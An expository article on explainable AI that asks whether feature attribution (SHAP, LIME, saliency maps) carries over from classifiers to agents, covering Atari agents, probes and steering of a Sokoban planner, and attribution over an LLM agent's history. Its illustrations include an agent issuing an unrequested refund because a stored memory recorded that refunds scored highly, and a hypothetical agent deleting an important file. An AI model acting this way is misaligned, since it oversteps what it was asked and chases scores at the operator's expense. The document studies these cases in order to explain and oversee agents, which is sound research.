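# Explaining what AI agents do: whether feature attribution carries over from classifiers

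## What feature attribution assumes and how agents differ from classifiers

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that studies why a model produced a particular output. Its best-known technique, feature attribution, scores each part of a model's input for its influence on one output. The technique was developed largely for classifiers, models that take in one input and return one label, such as "cat" for a photograph or "refuse" for a loan application. An AI agent, by contrast, works over many steps, and at each one it observes, chooses an action and receives the result. It might book flights or repair software, and by the twentieth step it may have written most of its input itself. Feature attribution still produces scores for an agent, but it is less clear what they explain than in the loan example, where they measure how much each part of the application influenced the refusal.

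### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a lender's model takes a list of facts about an applicant, x, and returns a probability of approval, y = f(x). The function f is the same for every applicant. The applicant supplies x, the model runs once, and the output to explain is a single number.

In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must give the "principal reasons". America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* explains to its members that an answer like "you failed to reach our qualifying score" is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the rule, gives more detail in an official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must be factors that the lender's system actually scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender can name a factor, such as "length of residence", without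 saying how or why it counted against the applicant. One acceptable method is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for other applicants and report the biggest shortfalls, which is a simple form of feature attribution.

So the law requires a short list of influential inputs, and attribution methods produce such a list. Lenders typically use two of these methods, SHAP and LIME, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025). The CFPB withdrew its two circulars on refusal notices, one of them specifically about complex algorithms, on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). Colorado has chosen a different kind of disclosure. From 1 January 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that an AI used to refuse them and give them a way to correct it (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*).

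### How the scores work

SHAP rests on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, a feature's Shapley value is its average added effect over all orders in which the features could be introduced. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several existing explanation methods under this one formula:

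$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

F is the full set of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The bracket is the change in output from adding feature i to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Take an applicant with two features, income and debt. With neither known, the approval probability is 0.2. With income alone it is 0.5, with debt alone 0.3, and with both 0.8. There are two orders:

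| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two scores add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.2 and 0.8. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature effects, only this one has all three of these properties: the scores and the starting value add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features.

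The proof takes v as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the choice of v also has consequences. Most models cannot run with the income left blank, so somebody has to decide what "unknown" means. SHAP averages over possible incomes, which could be those of people with similar debts or, as a common shortcut, those of everybody in the training data. Suppose that switching from one convention to the other moves the "debt alone" figure from 0.3 to 0.5 and leaves the other three unchanged. Income and debt now score 0.3 each, so income is no longer the main reason, even though the model, the applicant and the decision are the same.

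LIME scores features by approximating the model's behavior near one input. It switches parts of that input on and off (words in a text, patches of an image), records the model's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of features, or 2ⁿ combinations for n features, so in practice SHAP estimates them. One of its estimators is a LIME-style regression with different weights.

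### What the scores leave out, even for classifiers

Income can get a large positive score even when earning more would hurt an applicant's chances, though the applicant will probably assume that it would help. In a model whose only feature is income, the income score equals the difference between the applicant's output and the average output, because the scores must sum to that difference. If approval rises with income up to a peak and then declines, an applicant just past the peak gets a high positive score, but a raise would make approval less likely.

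*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of example into a theorem about every method that is "complete" (the scores sum to the output minus the average output over some set of baseline inputs) and "linear" (when a model is a plain sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function). SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline input to the real one. For any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as rising with income and falling with income, a rich enough class of models contains one of each kind with the same score. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough. Such models can be built by keeping the behavior near the applicant fixed and changing it far away, around the baseline, until the scores match. A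 test that uses only the score therefore cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing. If it is guaranteed to catch falling models with probability 0.8, then for some rising model it raises a false alarm at least 80% of the time.

This is a worst-case result, and the networks people train might behave better than the ones in the proof. So Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether the scores could be used to infer which direction to move a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Every method was near chance on images, though each feature there was a single pixel, which makes the test a harsh one.

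They recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then querying the model repeatedly. For ten features of a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

The same gap appears in lending. Cheon and colleagues trained a logistic regression on a public dataset of home-equity credit applicants and produced refusal notices that each gave four reasons. For 92.7% of refused applicants, LIME's four reasons included none that the applicant could change, on its own, to reverse the decision. For SHAP the figure was 77.3%. This is partly because only 41.0% of those refused could have reversed the decision by changing a single feature, and 22.2% could not have reversed it by any change. Still, SHAP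 named a useful feature for only 22.7% of refused applicants, when a perfect method could have done so for 41.0%. The scores may well have been right about what drove the decisions, since a feature such as age can be a principal reason for a refusal even though the applicant can't change it.

Correlated features are another problem for feature attribution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that explanations that give each feature one score fail even for very simple functions if just one group of features is correlated, and it proposes scoring groups instead. This matters for anything made of text, where meaning rarely comes from a single word.

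### From a classifier to an agent

An agent has a policy, π, which maps its history to an action. The history at step t, written h_t, is everything available to the agent at that point: its instructions, its observations, any memory it has retrieved, and its own earlier text and actions. The agent draws an action a_t from the distribution π(· | h_t). The environment then returns an observation o_{t+1}, and both become part of the next history:

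$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid h_t),\qquad h_{t+1}=(h_t,\,a_t,\,o_{t+1})$$

A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and observations in one run. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) distinguish the static setting, where people judge a fixed mapping y = f(x) one prediction at a time, from the agent setting, where a trajectory succeeds or fails as a whole. They count a model that loops internally as static as long as people judge only its single prediction, so the same network can belong to either setting depending on what someone wants explained.

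A defender of attribution can reply that nothing important has changed. Most current agents run on a language model, a network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the weights are fixed, that distribution is a function of the text before it. This is y = f(x) again, where x is now a very long text that includes the agent's old notes, its memories and the results of its tool calls. Even a plan hidden inside the network is computed from x. So attribution has a definite meaning at every step.

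This argument is correct, so we can't simply say that attribution "doesn't apply" to agents. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that step-level SHAP or LIME can be informative if it comes with the alternatives the agent had, the state it was in, and some way of joining the steps into an account of the run. The problem is how to join the steps.

### What changes

An agent writes much of its own input. Suppose a user's instruction leads an agent to write a plan, and two steps later the agent makes a payment with probability 0.9. The probability stays at 0.9 if we delete only the instruction from the history, drops to 0.5 if we delete only the plan, and drops to 0.1 if we delete both. The Shapley values are 0.6 for the plan and 0.2 for the instruction, which is a fair account of that step. But if the user had never given the instruction, the agent would not have written the plan either, and the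 probability would have been 0.1, so the instruction's full effect is 0.8. The plan is a mediator, an intermediate step through which a cause has its effect. Feature attribution on a fixed history splits the credit between the mediator and the cause that produced it.

It is also less clear for an agent than for a classifier what it means to treat a feature as unknown. If an analyst deletes a tool's reply, the history contains a call with no reply, which the agent may never encounter in practice. Deleting one copy of a fact that the history repeats may have no effect.

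An agent's actions can also depend on chance. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model, given the history so far, assigns a 5% probability to deleting a file, the agent will delete it in about one run out of twenty, and nothing in the history up to that point distinguishes that run from the other nineteen. Attribution can explain why the probability was 5%, but not why the deletion happened in this particular run.

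Explaining outcomes is a separate problem, because success and failure belong to whole runs. One could define f(h) as the probability that a run succeeds from history h onward, and compute Shapley values for that. This is mathematically valid but requires many reruns. Ten parts of a history make 1,024 combinations, so at 100 reruns per combination, a single explanation takes 102,400 complete runs, in an environment that has to reset perfectly every time. Chaduvula and colleagues used a substitute that needs less computation on airline-booking agents, scoring summary labels of each run instead of the text itself.

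Finally, some of what matters may never appear in the text. Between input and output a network computes a large set of internal numbers, its activations, and an intermediate plan may sit there. Two models could respond identically to every history an analyst tries, one because it has formed a goal and is pursuing it, the other because it reacts to each cue as it comes. Their attribution scores would be identical. Put both in an unfamiliar situation and they might do quite different things. (Classifiers have activations too, of course, but a refused applicant seldom has reason to ask about them.)

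### Three questions about an agent

"Why did the agent do that?" can mean at least three things. Say an agent deletes an important file at step 14 and the task fails.

One answer to *Why this action now?* might be that the previous tool result listed the file as temporary. This question is about one distribution, π(· | h_14), and is the closest to the question that feature attribution answers about a loan decision.

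*Why did this run end as it did?* The agent may have opened the wrong folder at step 3 and then acted sensibly given that mistake. In that case the explanation is step 3, which looked harmless, and even a perfect explanation of step 14 would not include it.

Before deploying an agent on another company's files, someone would want to know whether it checks before deleting. A single run is weak evidence, whether or not the agent checked that time. Feature attribution may not help, because a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that attribution scores cannot in general determine how a model behaves, even on inputs very close to the one they explain.

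### Tools for testing an explanation

An explanation can sound right and still be wrong. Its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what produced the behaviour, and researchers have a few ways to check this.

Ablation means removing one part of the input or the model to see how the behaviour changes. If an explanation attributes an action to a certain email, deleting that email should make the action less common.

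Resampling means rerunning the model many times from a chosen point in its text and examining the distribution of outcomes. This helps separate what the history made likely from what came from random sampling. It also shows how a change affects later steps, which scoring a fixed history does not.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, such as the move a game-playing agent will make several turns later. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

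Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If adding the direction for "go left" makes the agent go left, that direction has some causal effect on behaviour, although adding a large enough amount can also just break the model.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose an agent is about to refuse a request, and researchers copy in activations from a run in which it complied. If the agent then complies, the copied activations carried something that affects the choice. Researchers can patch one component after another to look for a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

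Anyone who can run an agent repeatedly and edit its history can ablate the input. They can also resample if the system lets them restart a run partway through. Probes, steering and patching require access to the model's internals, which outsiders usually don't have for the leading commercial models.

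## Game-playing agents: saliency maps in Atari and internal plans in Sokoban

Researchers first applied feature attribution to agents on a large scale in Atari video games. In the 2010s, reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error with rewards, produced neural networks that played these games from the pixels on the screen, some of them better than people. Because an Atari frame is an image, researchers could borrow existing methods for explaining image classifiers. These methods produce saliency maps, which are heat maps of how strongly each region of the screen influenced the agent's output. Researchers soon began to infer strategies from these maps, then found that the inferences could fail when tested. Later work on the puzzle game Sokoban mostly looked for a plan inside the network instead of attributing the agent's output to parts of the screen.

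### How a saliency map works

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that blurs one small patch of the screen and measures how much the agent's output changes. Blurring mostly just removes information, whereas covering the patch with a grey square would also add an edge and a colour that the network might react to.

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j)=I_t\odot(1-M_{ij})+A(I_t)\odot M_{ij}$$

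$$S(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\,\bigl\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\bigr\rVert^2$$

I_t is the current frame and A(I_t) is a blurred copy of it. M_ij is a mask that is close to 1 at pixel (i, j) and fades to 0 around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so Φ is the original frame blurred around that pixel. I_{1:t} is the sequence of frames so far, and I′_{1:t} is the same sequence with Φ as its last frame. π_u is the network's list of raw scores, one per action, which it then converts into probabilities. The saliency S is half the squared distance between the lists of scores for the two sequences.

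Suppose an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong gives "up", "down" and "stay" raw scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.0, 1.5 and 1.0, so the ball's saliency is ½(1² + 1² + 0²) = 1. If blurring the scoreboard doesn't change the scores, its saliency is 0. Squaring removes the sign of each change, so the map doesn't show whether the ball made "up" more or less likely.

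Greydanus and colleagues repeated the calculation for every fifth pixel and filled in the gaps. They also made a second map for the network's estimate of its future reward. Other perturbation methods follow the same pattern. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four, including one that covers patches completely and another that uses randomly generated masks.

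### What researchers read in the maps

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues at first thought it had learned to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. But according to the saliency maps, almost nothing mattered as the ball approached except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability by making a precise series of moves that worked against this particular opponent.

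This may be right, but the blur affects only the current frame, and these agents were recurrent networks, which carry internal numbers forward from one step to the next. If earlier frames had already shown where the ball was going, blurring it now would change little, however much the agent relied on it. Greydanus and colleagues were aware of this problem and ran a preliminary test in which they shrank the numbers in the network's memory by 1% at each step. In Pong and Breakout, this had the most effect just before the ball reached the paddle. But as they pointed out, the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

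Their best evidence comes from a case where they knew the answer in advance. They trained agents to imitate an expert player and added a row of pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely move, or random values for the control agents. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds of agent apart by behaviour alone, but the saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games. They then showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students. The share who picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy was 35.5% without the maps and 58.1% with them.

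A saliency map can reveal that an agent depends on something it shouldn't, but it is harder to read a strategy from one. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball bounces above the wall and scores quickly. The saliency maps for the agent's reward estimate highlighted the area where the tunnel would form, and a natural inference was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels.

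### Turning the readings into experiments

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how often researchers had tested such inferences. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 claims, 40 of which proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were hard to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

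They proposed stating each claim in a fixed form: some object is salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. A claim in this form predicts what should happen when the game changes. To change the game, they used ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers edit the game's state, such as the position of the bricks. The resulting screen is one the game could really draw, unlike a blurred frame. For each edited state, they computed three types of saliency map: one using the blurring method, one using gradients (how fast the output changes as each pixel changes), and one masking whole objects.

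If the Breakout agent looks for tunnels, the bright region should move when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and in another test also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The bright region did not simply follow the tunnel. It weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and mirroring the scene did not produce a mirrored map. The agent's response depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so it had not learned a general rule about aiming at tunnels.

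The other two tests used Amidar, a game a bit like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to track its progress along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues reset the score to zero at intervals, randomised it, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, so the score did matter. But the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way in every condition, and changes in saliency were at best weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The map correctly showed that the agent depended on the score, but the score's brightness on the map was almost no guide to how much a given change would reduce performance.

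They also tested the impression that enemies become more salient as they get closer. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed this tendency modestly, and another showed a weaker tendency in the opposite direction. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, distance had no detectable effect on the saliency of any of the five.

These agents were different from the ones in the earlier paper and had no memory, so the results don't refute what Greydanus and colleagues concluded about their own Breakout agent, but they do undermine the kind of inference behind it. Blurring measures how pixels affect an output. The person looking at the map inferred from this that the agent "aims at tunnels", which is a claim about a concept and should hold across many screens. Atrey and colleagues therefore called saliency maps "an exploratory tool", useful for suggesting hypotheses that then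 have to be tested.

### Shapley values for a policy

Other researchers asked what an attribution score for an agent should explain. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued that earlier uses of Shapley values for reinforcement learning agents were incorrect or incomplete. Their fuller version of the theory, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), separates three targets of explanation: behaviour (the probability of an action), outcomes (the reward the agent can expect to collect), and predictions (an estimate of that reward).

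As with classifiers, the method needs a rule for what the agent does when some features are unknown. For behaviour, the rule is:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr]$$

C is the set of known features in state s. The rule averages the probability of action a over all the states the agent visits that share those features, giving more weight to states it visits more often. To score outcomes, the agent acts on this partial information whenever it is in state s and acts normally everywhere else. The outcome score therefore includes the later consequences of a decision, but attributes them to the features present at one step.

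Their example is a car that follows road signs. At one junction the sign reads "right, 10 miles" and the car turns right. At the next it reads "left, 2 miles", and the car turns left and arrives. Each move costs 1 and arrival earns 10. At the first junction the left and right turns lead to equally long routes, while a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map. The arrow and the distance turn out to have equal scores:

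| Score of each feature | Behaviour (action taken) | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the car turns but not the result. At the second, turning right gives a return of −1 and turning left gives 9, so a car with no information would average 4. The sign raises the return from 4 to 9, and its two features share that gain of 5 equally. The sign's effect on predictions is different again, since reading 10 miles lowers the predicted remaining reward and reading 2 miles raises it.

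A saliency map of an Atari agent's policy explains something different from a map of its reward estimate. Beechey and colleagues point out that neither behaviour scores nor prediction scores explain outcomes. For example, in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, good play always leads to a draw, so every square has a prediction score of zero. But the outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two marks that the agent has to block.

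The convention for unknown features still matters. The distance reading gets half the credit for the car's turns even if the car uses only the arrow, because the two always vary together in the states this car visits. An agent's behaviour helps create such correlations because it determines which states the agent visits.

Calculating these scores exactly takes so much computation that a 4-by-4 version of the game Minesweeper, with 16 features and about 175,000 states, is close to the limit. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a faster approximate method that can also keep up as an agent's behaviour changes. But all of these scores are for features that the agent observes, and they don't show what the network does between observing and acting. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement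 Learning*, similarly argue that another technique from classifiers, which explains a decision by finding the smallest change in the input that would have reversed it, can't carry over unchanged, partly because an agent may have goals and plans.

### A Sokoban agent without a built-in planner

Researchers can look for such a plan in agents that play Sokoban. The player moves around a small grid of walls and floor and must push four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Researchers use the game to study planning because a player who always makes the move that looks best at the moment will often get stuck.

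Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is "model-free", meaning that nobody gave it a simulator of the game or a procedure for searching through possible moves. It learned only from rewards for playing well, over 250 million steps of play. Even so, DRC networks solve more levels when they have extra time before moving, which made people suspect that they plan, though complicated rules of thumb could in principle produce the same behaviour.

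The network's design makes it unusually easy to examine. It has three layers and runs through all of them three times (three "ticks") before each move. Each layer holds a grid the same shape as the board, with 32 numbers for every square, and carries it forward from step to step. The numbers at a square's position are therefore the obvious place to look for anything the network stores about that square.

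Bush and colleagues did not use saliency maps because the maps can depend on subjective interpretation, a concern for which they cited Atrey and colleagues. They set three conditions for calling the agent a planner: it forms sequences of future actions, it evaluates those sequences by predicting their consequences, and those sequences influence what it does.

### Reading the plan

They guessed that a plan might consist of two facts about each square, namely the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five values (up, down, left, right or never). The researchers let the agent play 3,000 levels, labelled every square at every step according to what the agent went on to do, and trained linear probes to predict the labels from the network's activations. The smallest probe used only the 32 activations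 at the square whose label it was predicting.

A probe with enough capacity might compute the route itself, so Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board as a baseline. On 1,000 new levels, the probes that used activations did far better than the baselines. Including the eight neighbouring squares in the input helped the baseline a lot but the activation probes hardly at all, which suggests that the network stores each square's part of the plan at that square. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

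*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar probes on a DRC network playing hard levels. The probe for box pushes had an F1 score of 86.4, and the probe for the agent's steps had 72.3. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

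The agent formed plans even on boards where it could not act and an attribution method would have had no behaviour to explain. When Bush and colleagues gave the network boards with the player removed, the arrows still connected boxes to targets, at least for a while.

### More time, better plans

To see how the plan develops, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' accuracy rose over those ticks, as expected if the network was gradually settling on the plan it would later follow. In individual levels, the researchers could see the network revise its plan. It might first route a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way, and a few ticks later switch to a longer route that worked. The ability to use extra time appeared at about the same stage of training as the plan became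 readable.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the trained agent takes extra time on its own. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching any boxes, even though every step reduces its reward. At the start of these cycles, the box probe's F1 score was about 51, compared with 68 at comparable moments elsewhere. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they replaced cycles with waiting of the same length, the agent made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most cycles seem to give the agent time to compute, though some are probably accidents.

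### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues used steering to test whether the network uses the plan that the probes read. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent would normally choose the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the direction for the move that would begin it. They did not change the board. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

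They used 200 levels for the agent's route and 200 for a box's route. Each set of 200 came from 25 original designs, rotated and reflected. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
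| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

For the agent's route, results varied greatly from one random direction to another, perhaps because almost any strong disturbance on the short route can sometimes steer the agent away from it. The probe directions still did much better than the random ones in every layer.

Handmade levels with two clear routes are a favourable setting. Taufeeque and colleagues used a more precise edit to try to redirect single moves at about 24,000 points in ordinary hard levels. Edits using the box probe changed the direction of the push as intended 49.3% of the time, and those using the agent probe worked 7.1% of the time. The edits seemed less likely to work when the push would get a box stuck. When the researchers counted success in any of the three alternative directions, provided it led to no obvious dead end, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%.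 If they stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it.

### How the network builds the plan

Both studies found that the box plan affects behaviour, but their findings differ sharply on how much the agent's planned steps do. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) largely resolved this disagreement by examining the network's individual components. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number for every square of the board. The team inspected all 96 and identified 59 "path channels" that store planned movements. A high value at a square in one of these might mean "a box here will go right". The channels for the agent's own steps affect its actions only when it is not pushing a box, which helps to explain why steering them worked so well in levels where the agent simply had a walk ahead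 of it.

The researchers then wiped what the path channels carried over from one step to the next, while letting the network recompute them from the current screen. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped does not fully explain the difference. Editing the path channels directly redirected the agent more reliably than the earlier probes had, with success rates of 86.3% for box movements and 53.2% for agent movements. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes had put some of their weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

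With the plan located, they could examine the weights that create it. A convolutional network updates each square by applying a small grid of weights, called a kernel, to the square and its neighbours. In this network:

- Some kernels start short path segments next to boxes and targets.
- "Plan-extension kernels" lengthen the segments square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker kernels allow turns, so the network tends to continue straight until it can't.
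- Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same extension kernels pass these back along the path, which erases a route that leads nowhere and lets another emerge.
- Where two directions compete at one square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. When the researchers removed the connections responsible, both routes stayed active.

This also explains why the agent prefers short routes. A short path usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses its competitors, even though the strength of a path does not encode its length. The researchers found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks that they trained separately. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 helped it solve a 40-by-40 level.

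It is less certain whether all this amounts to search. Bush and colleagues thought it resembled a search that works from both ends at once. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares the values of several complete plans before choosing one, though they had low confidence in this negative result. The 2025 account describes a process in between, in which partial paths grow, are cut back and compete locally.

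### Why the screen can be a poor explanation

In Sokoban, the player can see every wall, box and target, and each move has exactly one result. If the network always takes its highest-scoring action, the opening screen determines the entire game. In that sense, we could explain any move from the input alone.

An agent may step left at the start of a level and then step right again. An attribution method might give high scores to a box and two walls for the step left, and those scores could be correct. But the better explanation is that the agent's plan wasn't ready, and no object on the board corresponds to that. When the agent waits six steps in front of an unchanged screen, most of these detours disappear.

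The plan also covers more than the next move. The box probe predicts fairly well where a box will be 50 steps later, which a saliency map for one step doesn't show. Researchers can also edit the stored route, leaving every wall and box in place, and watch the agent follow the new route instead.

The network computed the plan from the screen, so the plan is a mediator rather than a rival cause, like the written plan that led to a payment in the earlier example. A different wall would have produced a different plan. Attribution could also score each square for its effect on the plan, which would probably be more informative than scoring only its effect on the next move. The edits show that the plan lies on the path from screen to action and that changing it is enough to change the behaviour, although the edited runs are artificial, since there may be no board that would produce exactly those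 activations.

We can predict a Sokoban agent's moves perfectly without a probe by running it forward in a copy of the game, which takes very little compute. But this doesn't tell us how to redirect the agent, and we have no exact copy of the world in which to run an agent that sends emails or moves money.

The better explanation therefore depends on what someone wants to know. A level designer who asks which wall made the agent take a longer route needs an answer in terms of the board, while someone who asks what the agent will do next, or why it is walking in circles, needs to know its plan.

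### What depended on Sokoban

The network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than current language models have, and it chooses between four actions. This let the researchers guess what a plan would consist of before looking for one. They could also label every square automatically by recording what the agent later did, over thousands of repeatable games that took little compute to run.

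The match between the board and the activations helped at least as much. The network stored a future push from a given square at the matching position in its activations, so a probe with only 160 parameters could find it. An agent that writes text or uses a computer has an enormous range of possible actions, and researchers don't know in advance where in its activations to look for a particular one. Its plan might also consist of things that no researcher thought to label. Even in the Sokoban network, researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found no clear interpretation for 21 of them.

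Some evidence suggests that the findings extend beyond this one design. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban agent with a different, non-recurrent architecture, and had preliminary results for a DRC agent in a small version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

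## A refund traced to a stored memory: attribution over an agent's history

A customer asks a company's support agent about a late parcel, and the agent issues a refund instead of answering. The run has not failed, so software that looks for errors in failed runs would not flag the refund. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to introduce a method for explaining any action an agent takes, including actions in successful runs. In the paper's illustration, the method traces the refund to an entry in the agent's stored memory recording that earlier refunds received high scores.

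The Sokoban network kept its plan in its activations, so attribution scores for its input could not show the plan. An agent that runs on a language model writes down much of this kind of information. If its whole history counts as the input, its memories, tool results and reasoning become features that attribution can score. A company that knows which memory entry led to the refund can then delete that entry.

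### Scoring components, then sentences

Qian and colleagues divide the history into components, each of which is one observation or one action, such as the customer's message, a retrieved memory or a thought. They show the model the history one component at a time and record how likely it is, at each point, to take the action it eventually took:

$$\psi_i=\log p(a\mid C_1,\dots,C_i),\qquad g_i=\psi_i-\psi_{i-1}$$

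Here a is the action, C_1 to C_i are the first i components, and g_i is the "temporal gain" of component i. With invented numbers, the refund might look like this:

| History revealed so far | Probability of refund | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and the customer's question | 0.02 | |
| Plus the memory of highly rated refunds | 0.50 | 3.22 |
| Plus the agent's thought that a refund would please the customer | 0.80 | 0.47 |

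The temporal gain considers components only in the order they occurred, so it needs one calculation per component, while a Shapley value needs one per combination. But a component gets credit only for what it adds to the components before it. If a refund policy and a tool result make a refund likely only in combination, whichever comes second gets all the credit.

The second stage looks for the important sentences within the highest-scoring components. It gives each sentence s two scores:

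$$\mathrm{Drop}(s)=\log p(a\mid C)-\log p(a\mid C\setminus s)$$

$$\mathrm{Hold}(s)=\log p(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid C)$$

C is the history up to and including the selected component. Drop removes the sentence to measure how necessary it is, and Hold removes everything else to measure how close the sentence comes to being sufficient. Suppose the refund has probability 0.50 given C, 0.02 without the sentence about high scores, and 0.20 given that sentence alone. Drop is then 3.22 and Hold is −0.92, for a total of 2.30. The term log p(a | C) cancels in the sum, so the total is the refund's log-probability given the sentence alone minus its log-probability given everything in C except the sentence.

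### How well it worked

The refund is an illustration that Qian and colleagues did not test. They tested eight runs, seven of which they designed themselves. In four of the runs the agent behaves well, and in the other four it does something undesirable without any explicit error. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, generated the runs and computed the scores.

The run most like the refund case involves a family financial assistant told to be very frugal. The user ignores its advice, buys an expensive laptop and reports using it to earn $800. When the user later asks about a $1,000 chair, the assistant recommends buying it. The user's report about the laptop got the highest component score, and the sentence about the $800 ranked first within that report.

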